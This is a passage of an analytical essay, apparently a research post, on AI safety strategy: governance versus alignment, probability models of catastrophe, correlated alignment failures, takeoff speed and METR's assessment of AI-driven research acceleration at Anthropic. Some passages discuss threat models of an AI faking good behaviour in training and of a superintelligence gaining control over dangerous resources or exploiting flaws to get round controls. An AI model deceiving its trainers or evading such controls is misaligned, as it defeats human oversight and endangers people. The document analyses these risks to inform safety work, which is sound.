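Whether competition improves or erodes safety depends largely on whether people can trace the harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A crash has an obvious cause, and regulators could take a company off the road. In social media, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still argue about the damage, and regulators have been slow to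 act. An AI company that skips safety research looks more like the social media case, at least until something goes badly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although rival armies have some of the strongest reasons to cut corners.

### Governance before alignment

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard's Kennedy School as a professor of public policy, worries more about AI companies than about the systems they build. He began working on technical AI safety after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018, but by 2022 or 2023 he thought the field lacked good governance more than it lacked foolproof technical tools. His *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) opens with Plutarch's remark that politics is a way of life and doesn't end on arrival like a sea voyage. On this view, the work of keeping AI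 safe would continue even after an alignment breakthrough.

In June 2026 Casper told Shapira that he put the chance of doom at 5 to 10 per cent. He thinks it more likely that a handful of companies will hold extremely powerful AI while the public gradually becomes too weak to restrain them. He favours taxes and regulation for the leading laboratories, and he supports a pause in AI development. His concern resembles Davidson and colleagues' warning about coups carried out with obedient machines, but he goes further and would halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

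A technical alignment researcher objected in the comments on *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that practically everyone in the field already talks about governance and competition, and asked whom Casper was arguing against. This is a fair criticism of how Casper describes his colleagues, but it doesn't settle what an additional researcher should work on.

The more serious problem is that Casper's two proposals work well only together. If governments pause AI, halting alignment research does little harm, because nobody is building the systems that need it. If the research stops but governments don't pause AI, companies will build the same systems knowing less about how to control them. Competition makes this outcome quite likely, since it gives companies a reason to resist a pause and governments a reason to listen to them. On Casper's own estimate of 5 to 10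 per cent, that is a large risk.

Governance also needs technical work, because an inspector can't enforce a rule without some way to test whether a system follows it. Casper still spends about half his time on technical research, mainly on safeguards that users can't easily remove from open models. He told Shapira that if the field made those safeguards ten times as robust, he might switch to governance full-time.

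## A simple model of when one condition dominates

Christiano has argued that new researchers should go into alignment, while Casper prefers governance. The better choice depends partly on which of the necessary conditions are already likely to hold. Simple multiplication makes the disagreement easier to see. The numbers are illustrative except where a named work supplies them, so only the patterns matter.

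Suppose that the transition to advanced AI succeeds only if n conditions all hold, that they are independent, and that their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. The chance of success is the product:

success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If success requires five conditions that each hold with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 59 per cent. A small increase in one probability raises the chance of success by that increase times the product of the other probabilities. This product equals the chance of success divided by that condition's probability, so the same increase helps most on the weakest condition. With two conditions at 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the chance of success is 40 per cent. One extra percentage point on the weaker condition adds 0.8 of a point to the total, and one extra point on the stronger condition adds 0.5. The weakest condition dominates when all the others are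 close to 1.

Reliability engineers use the same calculation, called Birnbaum's measure, to find the most important part of a machine. According to lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, it is the probability that a part is critical, meaning that the system works if and only if that part does. For alignment, it is the probability that everything else goes well.

### A fast case and a slow case

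In the fast case, one developer gets far ahead, and alignment succeeds with probability 0.3. Three other conditions each hold with probability 0.95: nobody steals the system, its operators don't seize power with it, and no war breaks out in the meantime. In the slow case, many developers advance together, and alignment succeeds with probability 0.9, but four other conditions each hold with probability 0.5: developers avoid racing, misuse stays limited, rival states keep the peace, and institutions keep serving people.

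| | Fast takeoff, one winner | Slow takeoff, many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Other conditions | three at 0.95 | four at 0.5 |
| Chance of success | 26% | 5.6% |
| Gain from raising alignment by 0.1 | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Gain from raising one other condition | 1.4 points (from 0.95 to 1) | 1.1 points (from 0.5 to 0.6) |
| Success if alignment were certain | 86% | 6.3% |
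| Success if everything else were certain | 30% | 90% |

Alignment dominates the fast case, because perfect work on the other three conditions would still leave a 70 per cent chance of failure. No condition dominates the slow case. Raising all four probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6 would roughly double the chance of success, to about 13 per cent, but raising any one of them does little. The slow case has the lower total only because all four of its probabilities are set at 0.5, so the table is not evidence that slow takeoffs are more dangerous.

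MacAskill and Moorhouse would object to the 0.95s. Setting the other conditions that high assumes that an aligned system would let its owners solve or postpone everything else, which has to be shown before alignment can be called the single bottleneck. If the three other conditions in the fast case are at 0.5, the chance of success falls to 3.75 per cent. Raising alignment by 0.1 then adds 1.25 percentage points, and raising one of the others by 0.1 adds 0.75. Alignment is still the weakest condition, and improving it still helps most, but the difference is no longer large enough to justify ignoring the rest.

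Takeoff speed also affects the probability that alignment succeeds, since a slower takeoff allows more attempts. Suppose that each attempt at an aligned system succeeds with probability 0.3 and that developers always notice a failure before it does harm. Three attempts then give a 66 per cent chance of success. If developers notice only half of their failures, and any failure they miss is fatal, three attempts give 44 per cent. Yudkowsky's claim that nobody gets a second attempt therefore depends on detection as well as speed, because a slow takeoff doesn't help developers who can't tell that their system is misaligned.

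The rule that improving the weakest condition helps most also assumes that equal effort adds the same number of percentage points to any condition. If effort instead raised every probability by the same proportion, all conditions would matter equally, because moving alignment from 0.3 to 0.33 and moving another condition from 0.9 to 0.99 both multiply the chance of success by 1.1. If effort halved a condition's chance of failure, the weakest condition would have an even larger advantage than the table implies. In the fast case, halving alignment's chance of failure would raise success from 26 to 56 per cent, while halving another condition's would add less than a point. Nobody knows how effort changes the probability of solving alignment. In the fast case, though, working on alignment could still be better even if each percentage point took about three times as much effort as a point on any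 other condition.

### The O-ring comparison

Economists know this kind of formula from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer modeled production that requires many tasks, where a mistake in any of them can ruin the product. Output is proportional to the workers' skills multiplied together, where a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that survives the worker's task. As in the safety model, he assumed that mistakes by different workers are independent.

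In Kremer's model, a skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are also skilled, so skilled workers end up working together. Safety conditions reinforce one another in the same way. In the slow case, raising alignment by 0.1 adds only 0.6 percentage points, but if the four conditions at 0.5 rose to 0.9, the same improvement would add 6.6. People who work on treaties therefore make alignment research more valuable, even while the two groups compete for the same donors.

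Kremer's definition of skill also lets the model cover failures short of catastrophe. A worker with a skill of 0.9 may ruin one product in ten, or may take a tenth off the value of every one. An unfair division of space that lost humanity a tenth of the future's value would count as a factor of 0.9, even if nobody died, and so would a one-in-ten chance of extinction. These are equivalent for someone who cares only about expected value, but someone who thinks extinction is worse than an equal expected loss spread over every future would want to treat them separately.

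Kremer's firms also cannot replace quality with quantity, since two mediocre chefs don't make up for one good one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* assumes that the economy also has "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. The disagreement about whether a world with many AI developers is safer is partly about whether keeping the world safe is an O-ring job or a foolproof one.

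### Ten developers

The slow case treats alignment as one condition with a probability of 0.9, but each developer has to align its own systems. Suppose there are ten developers, and each succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If a single failure is fatal, all ten must succeed, and the chance of that is 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if there were one developer.

Now suppose that the aligned systems can contain up to two failures, by defending people against them or shutting them down. The chance of no failures is 35 per cent, of exactly one 39 per cent, and of exactly two 19 per cent. The chance of at most two failures is therefore 93 per cent, slightly better than with one developer alone. The table shows what happens as the number of developers grows.

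| Developers | Any failure is fatal | The rest can contain failures by up to one developer in five | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 96% | 90% |

So whether extra developers help depends on the offence-defence balance. Every extra developer adds to the risk if one misaligned system can kill everyone before the others react, but extra developers reduce the risk if the others can hold it off, provided that their ability to contain failures grows with their number. If twenty developers could still contain only two failures, the chance of success would be 68 per cent.

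Containment is also hard to replace with better alignment. If any failure is fatal, each of ten developers would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of success for the overall chance to reach 93 per cent.

Some developers may be less careful than others. If nine of them succeed with probability 0.99 and one with 0.5, and any failure is fatal, the chance of success is 46 per cent. Raising the careless developer's probability to 0.9 would increase the overall chance to 82 per cent, far more than any improvement in the other nine could. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a similar point about the industry's money and reputation. One careless developer could devastate all the others, yet each has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear most of the cost. The paper concludes that firms need some way to police one another. In the fragile world, the lack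 of such policing is close to being the bottleneck, even if every careful developer has already solved alignment.

Having more developers can increase the risk even when all of them are careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best. If ten conscientious laboratories each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous design safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 65 per cent. Requiring several of them to agree first would make a release much less likely.

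The table also holds each developer's chance of success fixed as rivals join. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* drops that assumption. In this model, by the economist Li Gan, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan set up the calculation so that an extra laboratory adds danger only if it changes how fast the others go. The whole increase therefore comes from racing, as the share of computing power each laboratory uses to make its systems more capable rises from 11 to 50 to 95 per cent.

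Racing also undoes part of any improvement. If a rule made all three laboratories devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the modelled risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would respond to the extra protection by racing faster. These risk levels rest on assumptions, like the 0.9s above, but ignoring this feedback is a real weakness of the simple product, which assumes that people can improve one condition without changing the others.

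### Failing together

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the model. If all ten developers use the same alignment methods, and so share any flaw in them, they all succeed or all fail. The chance of success goes back to 90 per cent, and if they fail, there is no aligned system to contain the others. Alignment is then the bottleneck again. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives it as an example of dependence between components.

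If any single failure is fatal, sharing methods raises the chance of success from 35 to 90 per cent. Sharing does harm if the other developers could have contained a failure. In the table this lowers success only from 93 to 90 per cent, but the relative harm grows as alignment gets better. If each developer has a 0.99 chance of success and the others can contain up to two failures, the group would fail about once in 9,000 times with independent developers, and once in 100 with developers who share every flaw.

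*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to the safety methods one developer might combine. Ten independent methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail one time in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail a tenth of the time, as often as a single method.

They then compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as an AI learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Three practical methods shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. Methods with different weaknesses tended to be less practical. For example, a proposed AI that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals would probably be less capable than ordinary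 systems for some time.

The comparison is a matter of judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. But it gives a reason to expect correlated failures across companies too, because competing developers will choose the cheap methods. It also means a less reliable method can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. A funder who wants rival developers to act as a safeguard should therefore pay some of them to use different methods.

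Dependence between the conditions themselves can raise the chance of success. Soares warned against treating them as independent because they all depend on how competent humanity is. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is competent or incompetent. If it is competent, each of the four coin flips in the slow case has a 0.9 chance of going well; if it is incompetent, each has a 0.1 chance. Every condition still has a probability of 0.5, but the chance that all four go well is now 33 per cent instead of 6 per cent. With alignment at 0.9, the slow case's chance of success rises from 5.6 to about 30 per cent. When one condition going well makes the others more likely to go well, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent therefore makes the future look bleaker than it is.

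### When catastrophe needs the chain

Everything so far assumes that success needs several things to go right. Some sceptics argue instead that catastrophe needs several things to go wrong. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a chain of six links that would lead to a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means between minutes and a couple of weeks.

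1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into control over something dangerous.
5. Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do so. This is where alignment comes in.

The second and third links count as one step, and the fifth follows almost automatically from the earlier links, which leaves four steps. If the system completes each with probability 0.5, the chance of catastrophe by this route is about 6 per cent. Breaking any one link reduces that chance to zero, so people can choose the easiest link to break, which need not be alignment. Luuk, who works at Pfizer, would break the third or fourth. He wants developers to keep critical knowledge away from AI systems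 and to make dangerous actions require physical keys or the approval of several people.

To support this, Luuk simulated a researcher who tests one idea at a time. A very intelligent researcher picks the best idea 90 per cent of the time, while an ordinary one does so 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. The intelligent researcher finished up to about nine times faster, but the time its tests took limited its speed. When each test took 100 times as long, as he assumes for physical experiments, even a researcher who always guessed right needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Adding slow approvals at ten important steps in a purely digital setting cut the intelligent researcher's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

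The simulation illustrates his argument more than it tests it, because he fixed the time per test in advance. A system that could design quicker experiments, or run a thousand at once, would partly escape this limit, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Luuk agrees that purely digital attacks, where tests take seconds, can still be fast, and that companies have commercial reasons to remove approval steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes one such reason. In its economic model, a firm may give AI a step that people do better if that step falls between steps that AI already does. Human approval partway through an automated process is such a step.

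Luuk calls his chain sufficient but not necessary. Breaking a link closes that route, but a catastrophe could still come more slowly, or by accident. With ten independent routes like this one, each with about a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one leads there is 48 per cent, and with forty it is 92 per cent. Soares, posting as So8res, thinks most possible outcomes are ruin, and complains that people take him to mean that ruin would require bad luck. Both positions fit a model in which avoiding catastrophe requires every route to stay closed, and breaking any one link closes a route, though Luuk sees a few long routes and Soares a great many.

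Real routes are not independent, because they share links. A link on every route matters far more than a link on only one, and in Luuk's scheme the sixth link, the system's readiness to misuse its power, lies on all the fast routes. Luuk also considers whether every complex system contains some flaw that leads to critical authority and that a superintelligence would find. He concedes that controls would then be futile and only alignment would be left to work on. He doubts this, because the system would also have to get the access it needed to use the flaw, and act before anybody responded.

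Three disputed quantities would replace most of the invented numbers. Takeoff speed affects how many attempts developers get at alignment and how many other problems people can fix in time. The concentration of AI development determines how many developers have to succeed. The offence-defence balance determines how many of them can fail before the rest are unable to cope. Someone unsure about all three also has to decide how to divide effort between the possible cases, which is harder than finding the weakest condition in one of them.

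## Evidence on how fast the takeoff will be

AI companies now use AI to do AI research. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate until the whole takeoff takes only a few months. Nobody could measure this loop when Good described it in 1965, but some measurements now exist, most from one company, Anthropic.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company came to use AI to help build AI. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents much as people do at any technology company. Early chatbots then gave them short pieces of code to copy, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Research also involves choosing what to try, running experiments and working out what the results mean, and most disagreement about takeoff speed is about what will happen when AI can do those parts too.

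People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the phrase in different ways, as Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in a METR note (2026) about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. Some mean any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others mean feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, or progress that needs no people. Recursive self-improvement began years ago in the loosest sense but hasn't started in the strictest. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask how strong the feedback is.

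### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of computer chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the one before. Progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

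They compare the two using r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done on software. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much, for example by running twice as many copies of an equally good system.

Suppose r is 1 and researchers have put in 100 units of effort so far. The next doubling of software takes another 100 units. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, but the following doubling takes 200 units. The doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, so software keeps doubling at a steady rate. If r is above 1, the work needed grows more slowly than the workforce, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

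In general, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of software, while the workforce grows by a factor of 2. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table below applies this formula, using an invented figure of one month for the first doubling after full automation. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better.

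| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 4½ years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 6 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | a little over 4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | about 2½ months |

The speed of research when AI takes it over matters about as much as r does, so whether r is above 1 does not settle how fast takeoff would be. If the first doubling took six months instead of one, software with an r of 1.2 would need just over three years for ten doublings, which is a slow takeoff. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still become eight times better in about four months before progress slowed down. Doubling would also have to stop eventually, because there must be some limit to how much performance software can get out of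 a chip.

Eth and Davidson argue from past rates of improvement in AI algorithms that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up paper by Davidson and Houlden, uses a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

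Their range for r covers every row of the table, from a takeoff of a few months to none at all. The range is wide partly because the evidence comes from a period when people did the research while computing power was growing. If some of the gains credited to researchers came from having more chips to experiment on, r with a fixed number of chips is lower than estimates from historical data.

### Chips, experiments and training time

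The main objection to this idea is that AIs doing research need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Doubling the number of researchers in a laboratory therefore does not double the number of experiments it can run.

If doubling the AI workforce multiplies the speed of research by only 1.5, because the researchers have to queue for experiments, the formula implies that each doubling of software would take about 6 per cent longer than the last, even with an r of 1.5. Without the queue, each doubling would take 21 per cent less time than the last.

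Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both this objection and the related one that companies need months to train a new model from scratch. In the past, better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them every month. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the queue would never get longer.

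This answer seems right for ideas that a laboratory can test on a small model, but it is weaker for discoveries that appear only in very large training runs. Outsiders don't know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from each kind.

### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The data covered test scores, computing budgets, staff numbers and how much the company uses its own models. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees.

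METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a result Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving at around twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

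People who look only at Anthropic's public products would see less of this acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

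Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

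*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from the spring, gives an example of the same problem. Anthropic had fitted a line to its scores and let the slope change at a chosen model. Progress after the change was 1.86 times as fast when the chosen model was Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it was Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. A company releases only a few major models a year, so one unusually strong model can change the slope a great deal. METR's November estimate is more reliable because it used more models, but its wide interval reflects the same shortage of data.

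METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the test scores. The tests cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy for the best models.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

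METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Taken at face value, the figures mean that without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, and that AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6.

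The estimate of 80 per cent is much less certain than the estimate of 1.9, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without its own models. METR relied partly on what employees told it. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity is different from the company's.

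Even if the employees were right about themselves, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times faster at 55 per cent of their work and no faster at the rest. They would then work about twice as fast overall, because the other 45 per cent would take up nearly all their time. Making AI better at the parts it already does would then achieve little, so the next large gain would have to come from AI taking on new parts of the work.

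Other estimates of AI's effect on technical work are mostly lower, but they are older and measure different things. METR's *Featured Research* includes a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported that early-2026 tools increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate from the same period that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times.

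Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate using data on Anthropic's code. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, although AI may well write longer programs for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

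METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that it might soon be able to. So for now, people still direct the work and AI makes them faster. Eth and Davidson's formula describes what happens once people are no longer needed, so METR's result does not measure r.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

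METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further, including shortages of data, new ideas, and chips for training and experiments. It saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. This is evidence against the objection about experiments, at least for the near future, but METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it is not confident in its conclusion.

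Outsiders can't check that conclusion either. The project's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for forecasting.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, making the dangers worse. He accepted that the decision makes METR's work harder to check. Both reasons could easily be true, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and readers can't tell how much the commercial reason counted.

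There are some grounds for trusting METR anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the dangers of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. On the same day as the main assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

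Bot Mutiny also reports some reasons for caution. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements. So the doubling is probably real, but the explanation for it rests on METR's judgement.

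### One burst or a lasting acceleration

Anthropic's doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a single step up, and the data up to October 2026 fit both. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace for the next three years, it will make as much progress as it used to make in six. If its pace instead doubles again each year, from two to four to eight times the old pace, it will make fourteen years' worth.

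Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a way to think about the first possibility. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents already contribute to research, but several observers think they are only picking the low-hanging fruit. If so, each new model may bring a burst of improvements as it collects everything within its reach, then a pause until a better model arrives. An analyst who measured test scores during a burst would overestimate the lasting pace of improvement.

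An experiment from the spring fits this picture. According to the news site The Decoder, METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster over 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work. METR then gave six AI models the latest version and up to $10,000 each for computing, and they made only small contributions. But contestants had already found the easy improvements, and the models were older than the ones behind Anthropic's autumn results.

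Mowshowitz expects the acceleration to continue. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. He quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's own data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

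These extrapolations assume that AI will take over the remaining parts of research as smoothly as it took over coding. These may be harder to automate, since nobody can quickly check whether an AI has chosen a good research question. But people who expected slow progress have lately predicted less accurately than people who extrapolated trends in a straight line. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Christiano also moved towards expecting a faster takeoff after the report came out.

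### Forecasts from before the report

Two models of the feedback loop predate METR's report and don't take its findings into account. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* came out before Whitfill and Cunningham's July 2026 note on it. The paper is less sceptical than people sometimes assume. It lists many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as a lack of data or computing power, or AI systems that become good at improving algorithms but little else. The economists find the evidence for each unconvincing and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

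Their paper also identifies the least certain link in the loop, which is how much improving a model's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. METR's November report bears on this link but doesn't settle it, because it compares Anthropic's progress before and after one date, and the economists would need to know how the speed of research changes each time the models improve. The economists describe their own numerical estimates as a loose first draft.

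The loop must have a strength above 1 for progress to accelerate. If its strength were, hypothetically, 0.2, each doubling of software would take 16 times as long as the last, so AI's contribution to its own progress would soon fade.

But a loop that is weak today could be strong later. While people do most of the research, better software increases only the part that AI does. Suppose, in a simple model, that AI's contribution carries one-sixth of the weight in research and that r is 1.2. The strength of the loop is then one-sixth of 1.2, or 0.2. If AI later did all the research and r stayed the same, the strength would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. Evidence of a weak loop now would therefore be a good reason to doubt that an explosion has already begun, but a weaker reason to doubt that full automation would start one.

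The date of full automation is also uncertain. METR's *Notes* include a simple model that Kwa published in February 2026, based on work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research around 2032, about five years later than the date in the extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes. Kwa's model predates the autumn results.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

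Nobody has yet measured r well inside a leading company. To do so, a company would have to record how much research effort went into its algorithms and how much those algorithms improved on a fixed amount of computing power, over several generations of models. Companies already have most of this information. The economists' paper lists the data they would like companies to publish, and McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would release an analysis of its progress within weeks.

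Controlled experiments would help replace surveys. In research notes dated 30 November, METR described a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training code run faster. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the groups shows how much the better model helped, without relying on people's guesses about their own productivity. A larger version, repeated with each new model, could show whether better models keep speeding up research or the gains level off. It would still cover only tasks that fit into a working day.

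Independent investigators also need access to more than one company. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers may mean that Anthropic is unusual, or only that its scores are unusual. OpenAI's figures suggest that something similar is happening there. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. Researchers are using agents far more, but the chart doesn't measure whether they are discovering more. OpenAI's stated goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and an outside team with the access METR had at Anthropic could check how close OpenAI is to that goal.

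The most direct test is whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research, but by then a takeoff may already have started. A company could run a smaller test earlier by handing one narrow area of research, such as making training code more efficient, entirely to AI systems for several months with a fixed number of chips. Efficiency doublings that each took longer than the last would be evidence for a slow takeoff, at least in areas like that one. If the doublings kept getting faster, the company would have a warning while people still ran everything else.

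## Whether a fast takeoff produces a single winner

Anthropic's doubled pace would put it out of its rivals' reach only if they didn't speed up too. More generally, a fast takeoff favours a single winner when the leader's head start grows faster than rivals can copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows. If they can keep up, several developers build AI far beyond human level within weeks of one another.

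In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo began with the argument for several winners, which he wanted to answer. According to that argument, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and no single project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Many projects would therefore advance together, trading and stealing technology, as countries did during the Industrial Revolution. If one pulled ahead, the others could form a coalition against it.

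Kokotajlo replied that a project can pull ahead without producing more new ideas than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project can use every public idea plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten rivals have 50 each. The rivals have 500 secret ideas in total, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas speeds up research, the leader's advantage grows. The rivals could pool their secrets, but Kokotajlo thought this would be hard because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If they did manage it, their coalition would itself be a project that could win.

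Kokotajlo expected the leader's secrets to stay secret for long enough. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one company. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A leading company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind's parent company was already covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a gradual takeoff, at 30 per cent or more.

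### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

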